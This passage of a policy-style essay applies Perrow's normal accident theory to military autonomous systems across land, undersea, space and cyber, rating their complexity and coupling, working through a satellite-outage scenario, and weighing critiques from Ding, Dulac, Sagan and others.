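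Isolation also offers some protection. Senior American officers have judged that the cyber threat to existing nuclear command systems is fairly small, because the equipment is old and has few connections. Its replacements will probably have more connections.

The article proposes that states promise not to use such agents against nuclear command systems. Such a promise is worth having, but an agent can comply only if it recognises those systems, and a shared satellite terminal may not look like part of one. In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) suggests a broader norm against any cyber interference with command and warning systems, though he admits it would be very hard to define. More practically, he proposes making one senior Pentagon official responsible for checking war plans and purchases for this danger.

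### How much backups and onboard autonomy help

Backup links are the usual answer to technical dependence, but they help much less when one cause can disable both links, as it can with two satellite operators who rely on the same warnings. If β is the share of each link's downtime that comes from a cause affecting both, and p is the chance that a link is down, then:

P(both down) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

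With p at 1% and β at 20%, both links are down about 0.2% of the time, about 20 times as often as if they failed independently. A second Starlink terminal on a vehicle protects against a broken terminal but would not have helped during the July 2025 outage. Pairing a Starlink terminal with a local radio is much better, provided the same jammer cannot block both.

If one satellite navigation system fails, some receivers can use another. In July 2019, a fault in ground equipment interrupted Europe's Galileo service for about six days, but receivers that also used the American GPS could carry on. Using several systems gives less protection against jamming, because they use similar frequencies.

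Fallback modes can keep a machine running after every link has failed, as they did with the wind turbines, but they do less to preserve people's control over it. Reduced control is acceptable for a turbine, which can shut itself down if it overheats, but not for a weapon whose software cannot recognise a wrong target.

Onboard autonomy makes links less important. A satellite outage has little effect on a robot that can drive itself home, and fleets of such robots would make a satellite network a less attractive target. However, if the robots all run the same navigation software, one bug could stop them all, just as an outage could stop robots that depend on the link. Commanders also still could not recall an armed robot until the link returned.

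None of these measures does much to help leaders infer why a system failed. A second warning satellite or a ground radar may show them that no missiles are coming, which is very valuable, but not why the first satellite failed. Better navigation on a ground robot gives them no information.

### One failure, followed from orbit to land and sea

Suppose that an army and a navy use the same commercial satellite network during a tense stand-off with a nuclear-armed neighbour. At midnight a faulty command cuts off every terminal for two and a half hours. The distances and speeds here are illustrative:

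| What happens | Time available | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| All terminals lose the network | None | Local radio or a second provider |
| A supply robot is 50 metres from a crater at 15 km/h | 12 seconds | The robot stops itself |
| An uncrewed surface vessel is 5 km from a shipping lane at 15 knots | 11 minutes | Onboard collision avoidance, or direct radio from a nearby ship |
| A UUV surfaces for its 12-hourly call and gets no answer | Up to 12 hours until the next call | Wait on the surface, or dive and try again later |
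| Soldiers run short of water and ammunition | Hours to days | Aerial drones or crewed vehicles |
| Leaders ask whether the neighbour did it | Days, or minutes if they also fear a missile attack | Other sensors, the network's owner, a call to the neighbour |

On land, the damage is small if the fallbacks work, because the robot stops and most units can wait two and a half hours for supplies. Nobody can take over the robot by satellite in 12 seconds, so its own software has to stop it. For the surface vessel, people have 11 minutes, which is enough only if another ship already has the codes.

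The outage affects undersea vehicles longest. If a UUV calls every 12 hours, there is about a one-in-five chance that its call falls within the outage. With ten vehicles calling at different times, about two would miss their calls. If one of those two dives again after 20 minutes because it is near a hostile coast, its operators go 24 hours without hearing from it, long after everyone else is back online, and may conclude that the neighbour has captured or sunk it.

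By morning, the navy is missing two vehicles and the army has had a night of failed missions, during a stand-off. Finding the cause can take hours or days. Starlink explained its failure within about three hours, but four days after the Viasat attack, Enercon still did not know why its satellite link had failed. Leaders can wait that long for an explanation in most crises.

Leaders can't wait to learn why a network failed if it also carried missile warnings and another sensor seems to show a launch. A Russian intercontinental missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so even an explanation that took only three hours would arrive more than two and a half hours too late. Leaders would have to judge from any warning sensors that did not use the failed network. Keeping at least one of those sensors separate costs money every year and looks wasteful until the network fails. Calling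 the other government costs much less, but in November 2024 the Kremlin said its crisis hotline with Washington was not in use.

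## Placing the four domains on one chart

The midnight outage gave a supply robot 12 seconds to stop and left some undersea vehicles out of contact for a day, although a single faulty command caused both. Placing the domains on Perrow's chart means reducing differences like these to two ratings. These are the figures to start from:

| Domain | Link delay | Tempo | Time-to-effect | Safe state | Reversibility | Hidden interactions |
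|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Up to about 2 seconds, until terrain or jamming cuts the link | Usually one robot per driver | 12 seconds to a crater 50 metres ahead, under half a second for a bullet | Stop with the gun locked | Another robot can replace a lost one, but a shot is final | A unit's own jammer can cut off its robots |
| Undersea | 13 seconds for a message and reply over 10 km, up to 12 hours between contacts | Few decisions a day | 2 minutes to a collision from 500 metres, 4 hours to a boundary 22 km away | Surface, rest on the bottom or go home, if the fault and the enemy allow it | A lost vehicle is replaceable, but a torpedo hit is final | Quiet vessels may not detect each other |
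| Space | Thousandths of a second during a pass, up to 8 hours for screening | One Starlink manoeuvre every 76 seconds | Often days to a predicted close approach, 2.5 days to a possible collision if all manoeuvres stop | None in busy orbits | Debris at 850 km lasts decades to centuries | Two satellites can dodge into each other's path |
| Cyber | A fraction of a second | Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds | 10 minutes for Slammer, 27 seconds to 29 minutes for an intruder's second machine | Disconnect, unless the computer runs something vital | Rebuilding takes days to months, and data without a backup is gone | Unrelated organisations share software and networks |

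The figures within a column do not all measure the same thing. The two-minute undersea figure is the time until a collision, whereas the cyber figure is the time until an intruder reaches a second machine, when they may not have harmed anyone yet. Link delay alone is also a poor guide to response time. A defender can disconnect a computer almost instantly, but only after noticing the intruder, which can take days.

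### Turning the figures into ratings

The ratings for complexity and coupling both start at low. Complexity goes up one step if people usually cannot observe the important interactions before harm begins, and another if the parts affect one another by many routes, such as shared software or feedback loops. Coupling goes up one step if trouble in one machine readily reaches others, and another if people usually lack the time or a safe state to stop it.

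The starting ratings assume a typical fault in one machine or network, with no enemy interfering:

| Domain | Complexity | Reason | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Low | The driver normally sees what the robot is doing, and few other machines depend on it | Low | A stopped robot does no further harm, and other robots carry on |
| Undersea | Medium | Nobody can watch the vehicle or reliably detect what is near it, but it has few neighbours | Low | Most faults develop slowly, and the vehicle can usually surface |
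| Space | Medium | Operators can track most large objects, but one satellite's manoeuvre can force another to move | Medium | A dead satellite endangers its neighbours, whose operators usually have days to respond |
| Cyber | High | Shared software and passwords connect networks in ways their owners do not fully understand | High | Damage can cross a network before anyone understands it |

The rating for cyber coupling is only narrowly above medium. In the worked example, the analyst was two minutes faster than the average intruder. If alerts always came that promptly and analysts always worked that fast, the rating would drop to medium.

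### The best case for each domain

Land has the weakest claim to the dangerous quadrant, but each of the other three has a serious one. The case for cyber has four premises:

1. Programs affect one another through connections that nobody fully understands.
2. Bad code crosses those connections faster than people can respond.
3. So many organisations use the same software that one flaw can reach a large share of them.
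4. Some of those organisations run hospitals, power stations and weapons, so the damage can kill many people.

Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, supports the first premise by arguing that software built as one integrated whole lets errors interact unexpectedly and tightens coupling. He was particularly worried about industrial control systems connected to ordinary office computers, because one expert had estimated that only about 100 people in the United States understood both.

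But Perrow also gives a reason to doubt the third premise. Most computers ran Windows, yet he thought the internet was "a remarkably robust distributed system", because its users had millions of different combinations of networks, firewalls and antivirus software. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update make that less reassuring, because each spread through software that many organisations shared despite their other differences.

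The fourth premise is the weakest. Perrow thought that a software failure killing at least 1,000 people might be only five or ten years away. Fifteen years later, worms and faulty updates have cost billions of dollars and disrupted hospitals, but there is no public record of any of them killing people on that scale.

A satellite in a busy orbit has no safe state. Thousands of satellites depend on the same tracking data, and many run the same company's software, so one fault could stop many of them from moving out of the way. A collision could follow within days, and nobody could collect the debris.

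The weakest premise is that so many satellites would stay out of control for long enough. Starlink's worldwide internet outage in July 2025 lasted about two and a half hours. If an outage that long stopped every avoidance manoeuvre in low Earth orbit, the chance of a possible collision would be about 4%, based on the May 2026 CRASH Clock. If recovery took nearly 11 days, as it did after the CrowdStrike update, the chance would be about 99%. Satellite operators might recover much faster, because they can send one correction to many satellites at once, but only if the radios still work.

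For undersea systems, the argument depends more on how people would react:

1. UUVs and crewed submarines may not detect each other in time to turn away.
2. An order from shore may take hours to arrive.
3. Some UUVs will carry torpedoes, and some of the submarines they meet will carry nuclear missiles.
4. A crew or government that cannot tell an accident from an attack may retaliate.

The last premise, that an accident would lead to retaliation, is again the weakest. The submarine collisions of 1993 and 2009 led to none, and without retaliation an undersea accident usually involves only two vessels. Unlike those submarines, a wrecked UUV has no crew to explain what happened, so the earlier record may not apply, but this does not show that retaliation is likely.

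### Changing one choice at a time

The starting ratings put cyber first, then space, undersea and land. This table changes one assumption in each row and gives complexity first, then coupling:

| Assumption | Land | Undersea | Space | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting ratings | Low, low | Medium, low | Medium, medium | High, high |
| Worst window instead of typical | Low, medium | Medium, medium | Medium, high | High, high |
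| Fleet instead of one machine | Medium, medium | High, medium | High, high | High, high |
| War instead of peace | Medium, medium | High, medium | High, high | High, high |
| Irreversibility instead of speed | Low, low | Medium, low | Medium, high | High, medium |

Rating each domain by the moment when people have the least time to respond gives a tighter coupling rating everywhere except in cyber, which is already at the top of the scale. On land the worst case is a gunshot, undersea it is a close-range encounter, and in orbit it is a newly launched, uncatalogued satellite. The domains stay in the same order because, although the worst case in each leaves people too little time, the failures do not spread equally far.

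Rating a fleet moves space level with cyber. Scharre points out that machines with identical software can all make exactly the same mistake at once, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to, because they make mistakes in different ways.

A large fleet also gives rare faults more chances to occur. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, a rate of 18%. But 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and a Pentagon task force thought there were millions of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft. The error rate per encounter was tiny. A test of one battery over a few hundred encounters would probably have missed the problem.

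War also raises the ratings, because opponents hide their plans and try to make each other's systems fail. Scharre compares this with automated share trading, where rival programs also interact at high speed without knowing each other's rules. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and on one day in August 2015 they did so more than 1,000 times. In war, nobody has the authority to impose such a pause on both sides.

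The last row rates coupling by whether people can make up for the damage, rather than whether they can stop it in time. Cyber coupling drops to medium because organisations can usually rebuild their computers, while space coupling rises to high because nobody can remove most debris. Cyber is then more complex than space but less tightly coupled. The chart has no rule for weighing complexity against coupling, so it cannot show which of the two domains is nearer the dangerous quadrant.

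### Differences within a domain

An underwater glider moves without a propeller by changing its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn that motion into slow forward travel. It surfaces regularly to report by satellite, so its owners soon learn of most faults. It may weigh about 60 kilograms, so a submarine hitting one at 4 knots would involve about a thousandth of the energy of the 20-tonne collision calculated earlier. An unarmed survey glider therefore rates low on both complexity and coupling.

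An armed UUV watching a strait rates high on complexity, because it operates where submarines do and its owners cannot see what it meets. Its coupling is at least medium, because its torpedo could hit a target long before the next chance to recall the vehicle. If an attack brought retaliation, the coupling would be high. These two undersea vehicles are further apart on the chart than the starting ratings for undersea and space.

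Cyber tools differ just as much. A patching tool that tests a repair on a copy of the system and waits for approval is low on both scales, because a bad patch harms only the copy. Self-spreading malware such as Slammer is high on both. But if the patching tool sent its repairs to every computer at once, it could cause a failure like CrowdStrike's, even though it was meant to protect them. How a program reaches other computers can therefore affect its rating more than its purpose does.

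Perrow also gave parts of the same domain their own positions. The chart in *Accidents, Normal* lists aircraft separately from airways, and it has three military entries, for nuclear weapons accidents, early warning and "military adventures".

### Whether anyone can measure the two dimensions

Perrow gave no units for complexity or coupling, so another analyst could apply the rule above and reach different ratings. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the concepts are ill-defined, that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, and that some of it appears to be wrong.

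Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* describes an earlier study by Frederick Wolf, who built an index of complexity from the number of processes and connections in each oil refinery. Refineries that were both complex and tightly coupled had more fires, explosions and accidental releases. This supports Perrow's theory, although the index works only for refineries.

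Sammarco tried to measure complexity in software. One of his measures counts the independent paths through a diagram of a system:

V = links − parts + 2

Four parts in a single chain have three links, so V is 1. With seven links among the same four parts, V is 5, and a fault can spread along more paths. Sammarco had 32 people operate a simulated lighting system, and they judged the more complex version less predictable, less observable and less usable. Five of his 15 measures correlated with their judgments.

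That is useful evidence that complexity makes a system harder to understand. But a lighting system has a complete diagram, while nobody can draw all the links between a UUV and every vessel it might meet. The domain ratings are therefore only rough rankings, and multiplying or averaging them would make them look more precise than they are.

The two dimensions are also hard to rate separately. Dulac, Marais and Leveson argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that tight coupling produces complexity, because a change in one part quickly alters many others. Shared software raises both of cyber's ratings, so the same fact partly counts twice. The two ratings can still differ. A dam is tightly coupled but easy to understand, and an undersea vehicle can be hard to understand even though its failure affects nothing else.

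Coupling, too, depends on more than the technology. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), a study of 70 American refineries, found a statistically significant link between a refinery's resources and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the process. By the same reasoning, a navy can loosen the coupling of its UUVs by paying for more relays and recovery ships, without changing the vehicles.

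A safe record also cannot disprove the theory, because an accident may still happen. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, add that the result depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. In the collision between HMS Vanguard and Le Triomphant, for example, each submarine was hit by something outside the system if each is treated as its own system, but if the two are treated as one system, their hidden interaction caused the accident.

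Silvast and Kelman still recommend using the theory, because designers and operators often behave as if safeguards could prevent every accident. Comparisons between systems are also easier to test than the claim that a particular system will eventually fail. If the complex and tightly coupled refineries had been as safe as the others, that would have been evidence against Perrow's theory.

The theory also concentrates on failures, yet a system can have an accident while every part does what its designers intended. Dulac and colleagues give the example of Mars Polar Lander, an American spacecraft. Its landing legs and software each worked as specified, but the legs produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. Any use of the chart for autonomous systems has to include such accidents, even though they stretch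 Perrow's definition.

### Organisations that run dangerous systems safely

High-reliability researchers accept that some technologies are hazardous but argue that good organisations can run them with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. The successful organisations made safety a shared goal, trained constantly, learned from near misses and kept backups. They also combined central command with local authority, as on carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

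Dulac and colleagues answer that these systems were never in the dangerous quadrant. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes. The researchers who studied aircraft carriers watched them in peacetime, when crews could delay landings or divert aircraft. In war, crews may have to keep launching whatever the conditions.

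This reply weakens the claim that good management can make any system safe, but the research is still useful. Air traffic control, for example, loosens coupling on purpose. Any sailor can also stop a landing, but nobody can force an unsafe one to continue. Armed forces could adopt that rule for ground robots by letting anyone nearby stop one but only its operator authorize it to fire. They can't do the same for a submerged UUV because nobody is nearby to stop it.

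In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow defends his theory largely by drawing on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who examined accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces. Sagan found that Perrow's theory explained them better than high-reliability theory did. Training was often ineffective, and groups protecting their own interests sometimes kept the organisation from learning. He also argued that adding backups can do more harm than good.

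An extra safety feature caused a partial meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, when a piece of zirconium broke off and blocked the coolant. Dulac and colleagues accept this objection to backups but think Perrow gave up too soon, because engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. Engineers can also provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship might sink.

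Perrow's article is less fatalistic than his critics suggest. He says that many systems began in the dangerous quadrant and that almost all of them became more linear or more loosely coupled. Jet engines, for example, are more linear than the piston engines they replaced. He is most pessimistic about systems that people cannot redesign in this way and that could kill hundreds at once. He thinks people should abandon or sharply reduce those systems.

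### Ding's argument about how militaries buy software

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) looks for the causes of military accidents much earlier, when contractors design the software. Armed forces have often used a "waterfall" process, in which officials settle the requirements first and users test the system near the end, when a bad design is expensive to change.

Ding examines three accidents and one success. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display did not show how fast the altitude was changing, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times. During development, an engineer with combat experience had demanded an indicator for this but lost the argument.

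The 2003 Patriot shootdowns followed a similar pattern. The system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in training exercises, but nobody had fixed it. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker, and ten sailors died. The backup mode of the ship's navigation system let crew at several stations take over the steering, and they lost track of who controlled what. The navy surveyed its crews afterward and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens.

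The success was the 2021 airlift from Kabul. When the air force's planning software began having trouble handling the number of flights, its developers worked with its users and had fixes in place within 12 hours. They could do this because they had built the software in short cycles, with users trying each version.

Some of Ding's evidence concerns accidents that Perrow never claimed to explain. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Engineers already knew about the timing error that caused the failure and had written a patch. Ding says this accident was therefore not "normal", and Perrow would presumably agree, since he excluded Challenger and Chernobyl on similar grounds.

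The two theories conflict more directly over the Vincennes. By one account, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number, and the old number went to an American naval aircraft landing elsewhere. When the crew asked about the old number, they received data on the wrong aircraft. Perrow could call this an unexpected interaction. Ding replies that designers should have foreseen the danger and made the system warn operators whenever a number changed.

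Perrow warns that investigators who find two faults after an accident rarely check how many similar systems had the same faults and no accident. Ding's study has the same weakness because it does not compare the three accidents with waterfall-built systems that worked safely. The Kabul case helps somewhat, but it covers one 17-day operation, and Ding acknowledges that a software mistake there would have had different consequences from those in the accidents.

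The theories mostly complement each other. Perrow's chart describes the danger once a system is in use. Ding explains part of how that danger arises, saying that the way armed forces develop software can make their systems complex and tightly coupled. His account also suggests steps officials can take before an accident, such as putting experienced operators on the design team.

Ding's remedy will be easier to apply in some domains than others. Ground-robot crews use their machines every day and can tell developers what goes wrong. Frequent network updates still need a staged release. Undersea developers have the hardest task because their vehicles spend most of a mission out of contact, and they can't test how the crew of a rival's missile submarine would react.
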